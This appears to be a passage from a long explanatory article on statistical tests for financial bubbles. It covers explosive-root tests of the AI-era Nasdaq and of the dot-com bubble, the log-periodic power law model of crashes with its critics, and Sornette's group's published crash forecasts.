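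The coefficients are also unstable. A 10% increase in IT investment was associated with a Nasdaq about 4% higher between 1975 and 1990, but 23% higher between 2006 and 2019. A formal test also rejected constant coefficients within each period. The AI-era result held across 121 end dates for the fitting period, even though the IT coefficient ranged from 0.35 to 2.65. But changing the end date does not remove the feedback problem, because the measures for 2020–2025 stay the same. One version with nine explanatory variables did reject a unit root at the 10% level. Its critical values match those for the full 1975–2025 sample, so the explosive months may fall outside the AI boom.

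As a placebo test, Chen and colleagues replaced the technology data with consumer sentiment, industrial production or a measure of expected market volatility. As with the technology data, they found no explosive remainder in the AI years with any of the three. They acknowledge that any adjustment will pass when the original series is not explosive. The Nasdaq result is therefore compatible with a rally driven by technology, but it gives no particular reason to prefer that explanation.

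The individual shares are a better test of the adjustment because they showed evidence of explosive growth without it. Nvidia's statistic fell from 4.16 to 1.53 and Microsoft's from 2.52 to 0.61, both from above the 5% critical value to below the 10% one. But a bubble can inflate sales as well as investment. Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, report that data centers accounted for $75.2 billion of Nvidia's $81.6 billion revenue in a single quarter. If some customers could afford those chips only because investors were eager to fund AI, part of Nvidia's revenue comes from the boom. Wang and Chen think the technological revolution is real but that parts of the industry are in bubbles, such as highly valued private AI developers and speculative data-center projects, which tests of listed shares would not cover.

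### The dot-com bubble, dated again

Both of the 2026 studies that corrected the test also applied their methods to the 1990s, and their start dates differ by more than four and a half years. Sarkar and Wells put the start in April 1995. Chen and colleagues find an explosive remainder only from December 1999 to March 2000, the last four months before the Nasdaq peaked.

Sarkar and Wells present their date, two months earlier than the original June 1995, as a benefit of handling volatility properly. But raising the threshold can't make the same statistic cross it earlier on the same data. The earlier date must come from another difference, perhaps the sample, since their chart of the episode begins in 1982 and the original data began in 1973.

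The adjustment for technology explains little of the late start date found by Chen and colleagues. Their unadjusted test dated the main episode to November 1999 to March 2000, with a separate signal in May 1996. The adjustment removed the 1996 signal and moved the start of the main episode by one month. Most of the gap from 1995 comes from their use of ordinary BSADF critical values, which are far stricter than the near-zero threshold of the original dating rule.

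The evidence for even those four months is weak. The adjusted statistic was 1.952, just above the 10% critical value of 1.918 and below the 5% value of 2.175. It fell below the 10% value when the team used technology data from three or six months earlier, or ended the fitting period in 1988 or 1992 instead of 1990. The team also converted quarterly productivity figures to monthly ones by fitting a smooth curve, which makes successive monthly changes more alike, and their regression included only one earlier change to account for this.

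The regression shows a more gradual change than the test does. Its predicted price followed the Nasdaq closely from 1995 to 1997, and the gap began to widen in about 1998. A price can be far above an estimate of its fundamental value for two years before the gap grows fast enough to count as explosive.

The May 1996 signal also disappeared from the unadjusted test when Chen and colleagues extended the sample's end date from 2005 to 2025, although the 1990s prices were unchanged. The longer sample raised the minimum window from about 38 months to 50 and also raised the critical values, so whether the test placed May 1996 in a bubble depended on how much later data the sample included.

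## The crash of October 1987 and the log-periodic power law

Explosive-root tests can date the start of a boom but do not estimate when it has to end. The log-periodic power law singularity (LPPLS) model is designed to estimate this end time by extrapolating accelerating growth and ever faster oscillations to a critical time.

The search for such patterns in real data began in engineering in 1991, when Didier Sornette was trying to predict the failure of pressure tanks for the European Ariane rockets, as Sornette and Johansen recount in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes* (2001). In 1996 a team that included Sornette and another that included James Feigenbaum, later a leading critic of the model, independently reported the pattern in share prices before the crash of 19 October 1987. American shares lost more than a fifth of their value that day.

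### From imitation to a crash hazard

On most days buy and sell orders roughly balance. A crash requires many people to sell at once, although most of them have never met and often no single piece of news explains it. Johansen, Ledoit and Sornette, in *Crashes as Critical Points*, attribute crashes to imitation. In their model each trader is either bullish (+1) or bearish (−1), according to the rule

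state = sign of (K × sum of the neighbors' states + σ × random shock)

K is the strength of imitation and σ the strength of independent judgment. If a trader has three bullish neighbors and one bearish one, the neighbors' states add up to 2. When σ is 1, that trader turns bullish 58% of the time if K is 0.1 and 98% of the time if K is 1.

When K is small, opinions across the market cancel out. As K approaches a critical value, clusters of like-minded traders grow until a slight push can tip the whole market one way. Near that value, the market's sensitivity to a push follows a power law that goes to infinity. Johansen and colleagues assume that K drifts smoothly upward and reaches its critical value at time tc. They also assume that the crash hazard, the probability per unit of time of a crash if none has happened yet, grows in the same way as the sensitivity:

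h(t) = B′ · (tc − t)^(−α)

With α = 0.5, the hazard doubles whenever the time left shrinks to a quarter of what it was. If the hazard is 2% a month sixteen months before the critical time, it is 4% with four months left and 8% with one month left.

The same law follows from the simpler assumption that the hazard h grows at a rate proportional to h^δ with δ above 1, which is Ord's condition for hyperbolic growth. The exponents are related by α = 1/(δ − 1), so δ = 3 gives α = 0.5.

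This part of the derivation is more an analogy than a proof. Brée and Joseph (2010), in *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model*, point out that the model's creators justify neither the steady rise in K nor the link from K to the hazard. Johansen and colleagues also choose the range of the exponent α for economic reasons rather than deriving it from the physics. If the traders form a square grid, the sensitivity has an exponent of 7/4, but a hazard with α = 7/4 would make the price infinite at the critical time, so they require α to lie between 0 and 1.

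### Why the price accelerates and stays finite

The imitating traders determine the hazard, and rational investors who know the hazard determine the price. If a crash would destroy a fraction κ of the price, these investors hold the asset only if its growth in the meantime makes up for the risk. Ignoring dividends, interest and risk aversion, the no-arbitrage condition is

growth rate of the price = κ · h(t)

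With κ at 25%, a hazard of 2% a month requires growth of 0.5% a month, and one of 8% requires growth of 2%. As the hazard rises, the price therefore grows faster until a crash comes, whereas a rational bubble with a constant risk of collapse grows at a constant rate.

Adding up the growth over time gives the log price:

log p(t) = A − (κB′/m) · (tc − t)^m, with m = 1 − α

Because m is positive, the last term shrinks to zero at the critical time and the log price reaches the finite value A. Its slope becomes infinite there because m is below 1. The opening table of growth curves lists this curve, with m = 0.5, as the power law with a finite end level.

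The hazard also becomes infinite at the critical time, but its total over the bubble stays finite. In the example, the total over the last sixteen months is 0.64, so the chance of no crash is e^(−0.64), or 53%. With κ at 25%, the price rises by 17% over those months if there is no crash. Johansen and colleagues stress that the critical time is therefore only the most probable date for a crash, which may come earlier or not at all. If α were 1 or more, the total hazard would be infinite and a crash certain, and investors who knew that would never have let the bubble grow.

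By the same arithmetic, if a bubble doubles the price and a crash would cut it by 30%, the total hazard must be log(2)/0.3, or 2.3, and only one bubble in ten should survive that long. Either nine in ten such booms crash before the price doubles, or much of the rise has another cause.

### The oscillations and the seven parameters

To get oscillations, Johansen and colleagues replace the grid with a hierarchy. They start with two linked traders and replace the link with a diamond, which has two new traders at its other corners and four links. They then replace each of those links with a diamond, and so on. A few traders end up with very many neighbors and most have only two, which is perhaps closer to a market of pension funds and private investors. In this network the critical exponent can be a complex number, and a complex power of the time left is a power law multiplied by a cosine of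 its logarithm. The full formula is

log p(t) = A + B(tc − t)^m + C(tc − t)^m · cos(ω log(tc − t) − φ)

| Parameter | Meaning | Estimate for 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| tc | Critical time | 1987.74 (late September) |
| m | Exponent; lower values concentrate the acceleration near the end | 0.33 |
| ω | Frequency of the oscillations in the logarithm of the time left | 7.4 |
| φ | Phase, which shifts the peaks and troughs | 2.0 |
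| A | Level at the critical time | 412 index points |
| B | Negative; how far the trend lies below A one unit of time before tc | −165 points |
| C | Size of the oscillations one unit of time before tc | 12 points |

The estimates come from a fit to the S&P 500 itself, not its logarithm, with time in years. Without the oscillations, the fitted curve is at 247 one year before the critical time, 339 one month before it and 412 at the critical time itself. The last month adds 73 points, compared with 92 in the previous eleven months.

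Each oscillation is shorter than the previous one by a constant factor, e^(2π/ω), which is 2.3 for ω = 7.4. An analyst can therefore extrapolate the peaks to the date on which they would converge, and Johansen and colleagues regard this as the main practical use of the oscillations.

Sornette and Johansen themselves write that many other mechanisms produce log-periodicity, including some in systems nowhere near a critical point, so an oscillation of this kind does not confirm the imitation explanation.

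### The fit to the run-up before October 1987

Johansen and colleagues compared three curves over 557 trading days from July 1985.

| Curve | Free parameters | Critical time | Variance of the errors | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | None | 113 | 10.6 points |
| Power law without oscillations | 4 | 1987.65 | 107 | 10.3 points |
| Log-periodic power law | 7 | 1987.74 | 36 | 6.0 points |

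Nearly all the improvement comes from the oscillations, which cut the variance by two thirds. Allowing growth to accelerate toward a singularity cut it by only 5%. So apart from the oscillations, the model's most famous example contains little evidence that prices grew faster than exponentially. Johansen and colleagues acknowledge that a plain power law is very hard to distinguish from exponential growth over a few noisy years, which is why they concentrated on the log-periodic formulas. An analyst whose series doesn't oscillate has to rely on the small improvement that a plain power law gives over an exponential.

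The paper's text places the critical time within a few days of the crash, but 1987.74 is about three weeks before it. The text also gives a different exponent, 0.57.

To cover almost eight years before the crash, the team used a formula with two more parameters, which let the frequency change at times far from the critical time. They then repeated the fit without the end of the data, which a forecaster would not have had. Several curves usually fitted about equally well. The table lists the critical times of the curves whose parameters the team considered plausible.

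| Last data used | Estimated critical times |
|---|---|
| November 1986 | October 1987 |
| January 1987 | September 1987, May 1988 |
| March 1987 | October 1987, January 1988 |
| May 1987 | March 1988, April 1988 |
| July 1987 | December 1987, February 1988, June 1988 |
| August 1987 | October 1987, two in January 1988 |

October 1987 appears in three of the six rows, but a forecaster could not have identified it as the right date. The estimates also do not converge steadily on one date, since those from May and July 1987 are worse than the one from November 1986. The team found nothing conclusive with data that ended more than a year before the crash.

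Johansen and colleagues call the method's predictive ability "not very impressive". They add that their theory implies estimates later than the actual crash, because a crash usually comes before the critical time. They also count the autumn of 1997, when a forecast crash did not happen, as consistent with the theory. An estimated critical time is hard to refute with any single case, because the theory allows the crash to come early or not at all.

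### Calibration with three nonlinear parameters

For many years, finding the best fit was difficult. Once an analyst has chosen tc, m, ω and φ, ordinary linear regression gives the best A, B and C directly. Choosing those four values requires a search, and the squared error has many local minima where a search can get stuck. Analysts used methods that jump between points and keep a record of the points already tried, but these methods were not guaranteed to find the lowest error.

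Filimonov and Sornette (2011), in *A Stable and Robust Calibration Scheme of the Log-Periodic Power Law Model*, removed one dimension with school trigonometry. They split the cosine into two terms:

C · cos(ω log(tc − t) − φ) = C₁ · cos(ω log(tc − t)) + C₂ · sin(ω log(tc − t))

where C₁ = C cos φ and C₂ = C sin φ. The phase disappears into two coefficients that linear regression can estimate, so the search covers only tc, m and ω. Filimonov and Sornette tried this on six-month windows of the Shanghai index from 1999 to 2011. For any fixed critical time, they never found more than three clearly distinct valleys in the plausible range. The rewriting makes the best fit easier to find, but the formula is unchanged, so the data contain no more information about the critical time than before.

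A search always returns some curve, so analysts discard fits with implausible parameters. Filimonov and Sornette keep fits with m between 0.1 and 0.9, ω between 6 and 13, and a negative B. The limits on ω exclude slow oscillations that could be part of the trend and fast ones that could be noise. Within these limits, the price completes between two and five oscillations while the time left falls by 90%.

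Another filter requires that the hazard never be negative, because it is a probability, so the fitted curve must never fall. This holds if the damping parameter, m|B|/(ω|C|), is at least 1. The estimates for 1987 give 0.61, so the classic example fails this test. Brée and Joseph found that the fitted curve fell somewhere in 18 of 30 published cases, and concluded that those fits contradict the mechanism meant to explain them. Sornette's group adopted the condition in 2006. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, later relaxed the limit to 0.8, because the strict version assumes that a crash is a single instantaneous drop, while real crashes last for weeks or months.

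The limits come from past bubbles and have changed over time. Brée and Joseph used the earlier ranges of 0.15 to 0.51 for the exponent and 4.8 to 7.9 for the frequency. Filimonov and colleagues report that frequencies before past crashes were roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 6.35 and a standard deviation of 1.55. With that distribution, about 41% of past bubbles would have frequencies below the newer minimum of 6.

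### Why the critical time is unstable

Even a perfect search can't determine the critical time if very different values produce nearly the same curve. For example, −(1.1 − t)^0.5 and −(1.2 − t)^0.375 are nearly the same after rescaling over a sample from time 0 to time 1, although the second singularity lies twice as far beyond the end of the data. The table shows each rescaled curve as a percentage of its total rise during the sample.

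| Time | tc = 1.1, m = 0.5 | tc = 1.2, m = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 17.3 | 17.1 |
| 0.5 | 37.4 | 37.4 |
| 0.75 | 62.4 | 62.9 |
| 0.9 | 82.1 | 82.9 |
| 1 (data end) | 100 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 143 (singularity) | 124 |
| 1.2 | | 204 (singularity) |

Within the sample, the curves differ by at most 0.74% of the total rise. If the price doubles over the sample, the gap is at most about 0.5% of the price, which is less than many share indices move on an ordinary day. The curves stay close because the one with the later critical time has a lower exponent. An analyst with 100 weeks of data could not tell whether the critical time was ten or twenty weeks away, and the curves separate too late to help.

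Oscillations narrow the range, because the spacing of the peaks gives separate information about the critical time. Suppose peaks occur in months 0, 8 and 12. The gap has halved from eight months to four, so the next gaps should be two months, one month and so on, and the peaks converge on month 16. But if noise shifts the third peak by half a month, the estimated critical time moves by about two months, to month 18.3 if the peak falls at 12.5 and to month 14.2 if it falls at 11.5.

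### Sloppiness and a thousand synthetic crashes

Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, trace the problem to a general property they call sloppiness. In a sloppy model, small changes to some combinations of parameters ruin the fit, while large changes to others barely affect it. They fitted the formula to the 834 days before the 1987 crash in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index and measured how sharply the squared error rises as each combination changes. For log prices, the error rose more than a billion times as steeply for the most sensitive combination as for the least sensitive, which consisted almost entirely of the critical time.

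Part of that ratio reflects the choice of units, such as days for the critical time. The team's simulations are better evidence because they don't depend on units. The team created 1,000 synthetic run-ups to the same crash by adding persistent noise to the curve fitted to the Hang Seng, with each day's error keeping 94% of the previous day's. They then fitted the formula to each series repeatedly as more of it became available.

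Averaged over all 1,000 series, the estimated critical time settled on the true one about 60 trading days in advance. A real analyst has only one series, though, and in a single series the standard deviation of the estimate was about half the time left. With 60 trading days to go, that is 30 days. The 95% range then runs from the current day to about 120 trading days ahead, so the warning amounts to saying that the critical time could come on any day in the next six months. (The 80% range given in the paper, a third of the remaining time either way, is narrower than this standard deviation implies. It should be nearly two thirds.)

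These conditions were favorable, since the synthetic prices followed the log-periodic formula by construction and the team chose the 1987 crash because the formula fits it better than it fits other crashes. When the team removed the oscillations from the formula and fitted it to real data, the estimate of the critical time became only slightly less precise.

At the time, forecasters estimated their uncertainty by moving the start and end of the data window, refitting the model, and taking the spread of the resulting critical times. Brée and colleagues objected that the estimates scatter because the model is sloppy, and that this scatter need not match the true uncertainty. They considered the published forecast windows overconfident because they were narrower than even their favorable simulations allowed.

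### Intervals for the critical time

Filimonov and colleagues responded to the calibration problem with a more formal method. For each candidate critical time, they chose the other parameters to minimize the squared error F. Plotting these minimum errors against the critical time gives a curve called a profile. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the likelihood of a date is proportional to F^(−n/2), where n is the number of observations. The likelihood interval contains every date at least 5% as likely as the best one. With 120 observations, these are the dates whose squared error is at most about 5% above the lowest point on the curve.

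The plain profile likelihood treats the other parameters as known, which overstates how much information the data contain about the critical time. The modified profile likelihood corrects for having estimated them.

The correction changed which date ranked as more likely for the Chinese bubble of 2015. The Shanghai index rose by about 150% in a year, peaked on 12 June and lost 32% by 8 July. Using the 180 days up to the peak, Filimonov and colleagues found two candidate dates for the critical time, 18 June and early July, with squared errors of 0.0604 and 0.0597. The June date was 64% as likely as the July one under the plain profile likelihood, but July was 91% as likely as June under the modified version. The frequency filter didn't settle the choice either, because the June fit's frequency of 5.85 was below the minimum of 6 but its interval ran from 5.47 to 6.07. The team interprets such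 cases as distinct scenarios, and the full interval for the critical time was very broad.

They also repeat the calculation for many window lengths, from 60 to 700 days in this example, and plot the likelihood of each date for each length. The plot shows whether a critical time depends on one choice of starting date. The windows overlap heavily, so agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

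The intervals are probably still too narrow, because the calculation treats each day's error as independent. If the errors were as persistent as those in the synthetic Hang Seng series, 120 of them would contain about as much information about an average as four independent ones. Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues (2018) also use profile likelihood intervals in *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?*, and describe the model's errors as potentially "highly persistent, but ultimately mean-reverting".

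### Eleven crashes in Hong Kong

Brée and Joseph fitted the log-periodic power law to all eleven crashes they identified in the Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. They defined a crash as a fall of at least 25% within 60 weekdays, from a peak that was the highest value in the previous 262 weekdays. For seven of them, the best-fitting curve had an exponent and a frequency within the published ranges. The exceptions were the crashes of 1973, 1980, 1981 and 2000.

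Researchers had chosen those ranges after studying eight of the eleven crashes, so only the crashes of 1981, 2000 and 2007 provide a fresh test. The model passed for 2007 alone, where the best fit had suitable parameters and put the critical time on the day the crash began.

The near misses illustrate the instability. Before the 1980 crash, the best curve had a typical error of 35.0 index points and a critical time 52 days ahead, but an exponent of only 0.01. A curve with acceptable parameters had an error of 37.0 points and a critical time three days ahead. Before the 2000 crash, the best curve had a critical time 290 days ahead, while an acceptable curve with an error less than 5% larger had one nine days ahead. The filters can therefore move the forecast by months with almost no change in fit.

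Brée and Joseph also criticize how earlier researchers prepared the data. In four of the eight Hang Seng cases, those researchers moved the start of the bubble from the lowest point after the last crash to between two months and more than three years later. They also usually fitted the index itself instead of its logarithm, which the theory allows only if the price rises by much less than the bubble component already present at the start. That condition fails in the six cases where the index more than doubled, but five of those six fits used the raw index.

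All these samples end at the peak, which nobody can identify at the time. They also include only booms that crashed, so they can't show how often the same parameters appear without a crash following. Brée and Joseph cite one wider search, by Graf von Bothmer and Meister, over three-year windows of the Dow Jones index from 1912 to 2000. With the hazard forced to stay positive, the fits gave a warning in only 65 of the 229 windows that were followed by a crash within a year.

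### Testing whether the oscillations are real

Random walks also produce long swings that a flexible curve can follow. To check for this, Johansen and colleagues fitted their longer formula to 50 randomly chosen 400-week stretches of the Dow. Eleven fits were about as close as those for 1929 and 1987. Six of these also had similar parameters, and all six came from the periods before the crashes of 1929, 1962 and 1987. The 1962 crash is the most interesting of the three because the team had not known of it beforehand.

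They then created 1,000 artificial series with a GARCH model, a random walk in which large price changes tend to follow other large ones. In 66 of these, the fit had parameters in the same range as before the real crashes, although they judged that only two looked much like the real crashes. This false positive rate of 6.6% is close to the conventional 5% for a single series, but anyone who searches a century of prices in dozens of markets would find many matches by chance.

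Feigenbaum argued that such simulations rule out only the particular random process used to generate them. *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001) tested daily changes in the log S&P 500 instead of its level, because the changes are largely free of the swings that a random walk produces by chance. If the oscillations belong to the expected price, as the theory requires, they must also appear in the expected changes.

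Feigenbaum found that the log-periodic component was statistically significant in data from January 1980 to September 1987, but not when the last year was excluded. Without that year, the best fit put the critical time in June 1986, sixteen months before the crash. He also found that the log-periodic formula fitted the S&P 500 before a dip of less than 1% in 1985.

Sornette and Johansen replied that it was "naive" to study a critical point after removing the data closest to it. Their objection is fair within the theory, since the formula accelerates most at the end. But it also implies that the pattern gives little warning. And a component that is significant only because of one year could also reflect something else about that year.

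Feigenbaum also had a theoretical objection. If investors dislike risk, they value a gain differently in good times and bad, and these changes could cancel the oscillations. Sornette and Johansen extended the model to cover general risk aversion and showed that the price still contains the log-periodic term, plus a second, possibly noisy term. The second term may make the oscillations harder to find in data.

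In a rejoinder, *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, Feigenbaum pointed out that the no-arbitrage condition rules out using the pattern to make money, because the average return, crashes included, must be zero. Johansen and colleagues accept this for the rational traders in their model, who already know the hazard. Anyone who sells shares on a log-periodic forecast is therefore betting that other investors don't know the hazard, which contradicts the step that linked the price to it.

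Other physicists, Laloux and colleagues, objected that a formula with seven parameters would overfit noisy prices. *Predicting Financial Crashes Using Discrete Scale Invariance* (1999), a reply from Sornette's group, argues that the ratio between successive oscillations is about the same before every crash, which accidental fits would not produce. Some pairs of crashes do match closely, with a frequency of 7.4 before the 1987 crash in New York and 7.5 before the 1997 crash in Hong Kong. But the frequency for 1987 varies with the fit. It is 7.4 in the two-year fit, 6.0 in a fit by Feigenbaum that starts in 1982, and 8.9 in the eight-year fit with the longer formula. These frequencies correspond to ratios between 2.0 and 2.9.

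The dispute over very large losses went much the same way. Johansen and colleagues found that the sizes of uninterrupted falls in the Dow follow an exponential distribution, under which a fall of 23.6% should occur once in 180 centuries. The 20th century had three at least that large, which they took as evidence of a separate mechanism for crashes. Feigenbaum found statistically significant departures from the exponential curve and considered the evidence for a separate mechanism unconvincing. Sornette and Johansen answered with new tests on the Nasdaq and the Dow, in which the largest 1% to 10% of falls followed a different distribution from the rest. Even if they are right that large falls form a distinct class, this doesn't show that log-periodic oscillations precede them.

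Chang and Feigenbaum made the most direct comparison in 2006, as Brée and Joseph recount. They calculated how probable each daily change in the S&P 500 before the 1987 crash was under the log-periodic model and under a random walk with drift, and the log-periodic model did no better. Scoring the models this way makes any trend hard to detect. With daily noise of 1%, a trend of 0.1% a day takes about 400 days to be two standard errors above zero. The oscillations are only a variation in that trend, so they are even harder to detect.

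Brée and Joseph note that the result depends on how yesterday's error is treated. Scoring the daily changes assumes that a price above the curve has no tendency to return to it, so the errors have a unit root. Fitting the level, as Sornette's group had done, ignores yesterday's price. In 2009, Lin, Ren and Sornette proposed a compromise in which the errors persist but gradually shrink. They reported that the comparison then strongly favored the log-periodic model. The evidence for the oscillations therefore depends on whether the errors have a unit root or only come close to one, which is also the hardest distinction to make with explosive-root tests.

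The 2009 model identified five bubbles in the S&P 500 between 1950 and 2008, and its creators counted all five as preceding well-known crashes. Brée and colleagues checked this against a fixed definition of a crash, a fall of more than 15% within twelve weeks. Twelve falls met that definition, and only two, in 1987 and 1998, followed one of the five bubbles.

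## Crash dates forecast in advance since 2002

Most of the evidence for the log-periodic model comes from crashes its users already knew about. Didier Sornette's group has also published forecasts in advance, which test the model more fairly. The results range from a clear failure in 2002 to a fairly good forecast for Shanghai shares in 2009. Many cases fall in between, and whether they count as successes depends on how success is defined.

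### Rules for scoring a critical time

A neutral scorer needs to define the event before looking at the outcome. One strict rule requires the price to peak inside the forecast window and then fall by at least 20%. The model's supporters use a looser rule because they expect a "change of regime" at the critical time, which may be a crash, a plateau or merely slower growth.

A hit in a narrow window is much stronger evidence than a hit in a wide one, because it is less likely to happen by chance. If peaks that meet the strict rule come on average once every two years, a randomly chosen month has about a 4% chance of containing one, and a randomly chosen half-year about 22%. When forecasters attach probabilities to their windows, about six in ten of the windows given a 60% probability should contain the event. If all of them do, the windows are too wide.

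The scorer also has to use the first published version of each forecast and count the alarms that came to nothing.

### The American decline of 2002

Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou made the group's best-known forecast at the end of August 2002, two years into a fall in American shares. In *The US 2000-2002 Market Descent*, they described the fall as an "antibubble", the mirror image of a bubble, in which the price declines from the critical time onward and the oscillations slow down instead of speeding up.

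The S&P 500 had reached clear lows in October and December 2000, April and September 2001, and July 2002, with gaps of 69, 105, 170 and 305 days between them. The last gap was 1.79 times as long as the one before. Multiplying it by the same ratio gave a next gap of 547 days, which put the next low on 21 January 2004. Curves fitted to the whole decline gave a similar forecast, in which the market would rise until the end of 2002 or early 2003, fall strongly until the first half of 2004, and then recover.

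Anders Johansen, who had introduced antibubbles with Sornette in 1999, criticized the analysis, partly because it used less than three years of data, compared with nine in his and Sornette's earlier study of Japan. In March 2003, Sornette and Zhou replied in *The US 2000-2003 Market Descent* that they had correctly predicted the recovery in late 2002. They had missed a sharp fall early in 2003, which they attributed to the approaching war in Iraq. They stood by the forecast and asked readers to judge it over the whole period to summer 2004.

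The forecast failed by that standard. The S&P 500 gained about 26% in 2003, and on the date calculated for its next low, the index was more than 40% above its July 2002 low.

Zhou and Sornette later concluded in *Testing the Stability of the 2000 US Stock Market "Antibubble"* that the antibubble was still under way in August 2003 but had since ended in dollar terms. Their tests needed three to six months of new data to detect such an end. They also found that it was continuing with the index priced in euros, pounds or gold. The dollar lost about a sixth of its value against the euro in 2003, which reduces the index's gain for the year to about 5% in euros, but that is still a gain rather than a strong fall.

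*Fundamental Factors versus Herding in the 2000-2005 US Stock Market and Prediction* made a further forecast from prices up to March 2005, using a formula with two extra parameters. The forecast indicated that the market was not ready for a solid recovery. The S&P 500 rose by about a third from March 2005 to October 2007.

The group had more success with an antibubble in China. *Antibubble and Prediction of China's stock market and Real-Estate* used prices up to 28 October 2003 to predict that the decline would bottom out at the end of that year. Shanghai shares turned upward in November and gained about a third by April 2004. They later fell well below their 2003 low, so the predicted turning point did not end the decline.

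### Houses, oil and two Chinese bubbles

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2009), in *Bubble Diagnosis and Prediction*, accept that the 2002 forecast failed, even with the index priced in euros. But they argue that it should be counted separately from forecasts of when a bubble will end. The model's critical time marks the end of a bubble but the beginning of an antibubble, so the model has no parameter for when an antibubble ends. They compare predicting the end of a bubble to estimating a baby's date of birth during pregnancy, and predicting the end of an antibubble to estimating the same person's date of death decades later. Counting the two kinds of forecast separately is reasonable as long as both counts include the failures.

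Jiang and colleagues list three earlier successes in forecasting the ends of bubbles: British house prices in mid-2004, American house prices in mid-2006 and oil in July 2008. The American housing study appeared in a journal in February 2006 and the oil study online in June 2008, and large falls followed both peaks. The British case is weaker because house prices there slowed in 2004 but continued to rise until 2007, so it counts as a success only under the looser rule.

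The forecast for China in 2007 is hard to score. In early September, Zhou and Sornette correctly diagnosed a bubble but expected it to end in early 2008, which was some months too late. Sornette presented this forecast at a hedge-fund conference in Stockholm on 18 October. As evidence of success, Jiang and colleagues cite an index of Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong, which peaked on 2 November and then lost 77% in a year. But the Shanghai index, the main subject of their study, had peaked on 16 October, two days before the talk.

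The best-documented success is the 2009 forecast for Shanghai. On 10 July, Bastiaensen, Cauwels and colleagues (2009) published *The Chinese Equity Bubble*, based on ten fits to prices from October 2008 to 9 July 2009. They gave 17–27 July as the most likely time for a crash, with a 60% probability, and their ten estimates ranged from 10 July to 10 August. The index dropped more than 5% on 29 July, recovered to a peak on 4 August and lost 22% in August.

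The peak therefore came eight days after the narrow window and inside the wide one. The fall was large and the wide window lasted only a month, so even a strict scorer should give the forecast substantial credit. However, Jiang and colleagues later described the wide window as an 80% interval, although the original note called it the range of all the estimates. They also reported an unpublished update, made with data up to 14 July, that put 80% of the probability between 19 July and 3 August. The peak came one day after this third window. A scorer who could choose among the three windows after the event could easily count the forecast as a success.

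### The Financial Bubble Experiment

Sornette's group recognized that critics could accuse it of publicizing only its successes. In November 2009 it began an experiment to test whether analysts can diagnose bubbles before they end, and whether they can forecast the end better than chance (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009, *The Financial Bubble Experiment*).

The group wrote each forecast in a document and published only the document's digital fingerprint, a string of characters computed from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different fingerprint, so readers could later check that nobody had altered the forecast. The group promised to reveal every forecast about six months later, whether or not it had succeeded, but did not define success in advance.

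The first round covered four assets. The group sealed three of the forecasts on 2 November 2009 and the fourth, for cotton, on 23 December. The table shows each forecast's 60% window and what had happened by late April 2010.

| Asset | 60% window | Largest later fall | Did growth change inside the window? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian shares | 27 Oct–29 Nov 2009 | 11% in 30 days, after the window | Yes, to a plateau |
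| European corporate bonds | 27 Oct 2009–16 Jan 2010 | 0.7% in 13 days | No, growth slowed one to two months before publication |
| Gold | 5 Nov 2009–25 Feb 2010 | 13% in 68 days, starting inside the window | Yes |
| Cotton | 31 Dec 2009–16 Mar 2010 | 12% in 32 days, starting inside the window | Unclear, as the price soon rebounded |

None of the four forecasts succeeded under the strict rule, and two did under the looser one. Sornette and colleagues reached much the same count, judging Brazil and gold successes, cotton a partial success, and bonds a change that came too early. The press coverage was more favorable. Swissinfo reported in *Test may burst myth around financial bubbles* that all four assets had shown a clear change of regime within the window or shortly before it.

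The falls are weak evidence for the forecasts. If a price follows a random walk with no trend and an annual volatility of 20%, which is typical of a share index, its largest fall over six months averages about 15%. The falls of 11% to 13% in Brazilian shares, gold and cotton are therefore no more than chance would usually produce. The 90% window for gold was also almost eleven months long, from October 2009 to September 2010.

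The bond forecast had little support. The group had fitted the model to 619 stretches of the bond data and got acceptable curves from only 11, compared with 69 of 212 for Brazil. After the first round, the group developed a "bubble index" to measure the quality of the fits, and reported that this index would have ruled out the bond forecast.

Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) listed seven assets in the second round of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, using data up to 12 May 2010. They diagnosed bubbles in cotton, gold and oil without forecasting an end. The other four had 60% windows:

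| Asset | 60% window in 2010 |
|---|---|
| Palladium | 5 June–5 July |
| Platinum | 2 June–4 August |
| Nasdaq Composite | 5 July–12 August |
| American property shares | 18 May–16 July |

The group published its assessment of this round on its own website. A strict scorer would record the Nasdaq forecast as a miss. The index had already peaked in late April, before the data ended, and it reached its summer low in early July, just as the window opened. By the end of the year it had risen about a quarter from that low. Gold appears in this list less than three months after the 60% window for the end of its previous bubble closed, although the second diagnosis used prices in Swiss francs instead of dollars.

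### Twenty-five windows and one correction

The third round was the largest. Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010), again in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, diagnosed 27 bubbles on 11 November 2010 and gave forecast windows for 25 of them. When they revealed the names the following May, they scored each forecast as 1, 0 or −1, calling the scores "somewhat subjective".

| Score for timing | Assets |
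|---|---|
| 1 (best) | Share indices: Sensex (India), FTSE 100 (UK), Hang Seng (Hong Kong), Nasdaq-100, Nasdaq Computer, Interactive Week Internet, Major Market Index. Also a Singapore share fund, two broad commodity indices, Freeport-McMoRan, F5 Networks, corn, cotton and the Australian dollar |
| 0 | Jakarta Composite, Kospi (South Korea), Intuit, palladium, silver |
| −1 (worst) | Taiwan's main share index, Starbucks, United Rentals |

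The group also published windows for copper and sugar. It diagnosed bubbles in Argentina's Merval index and the retailer AutoZone without giving dates, and gave both diagnoses the best score. Overall, 24 of the 27 diagnoses received a 1 and none received a −1.

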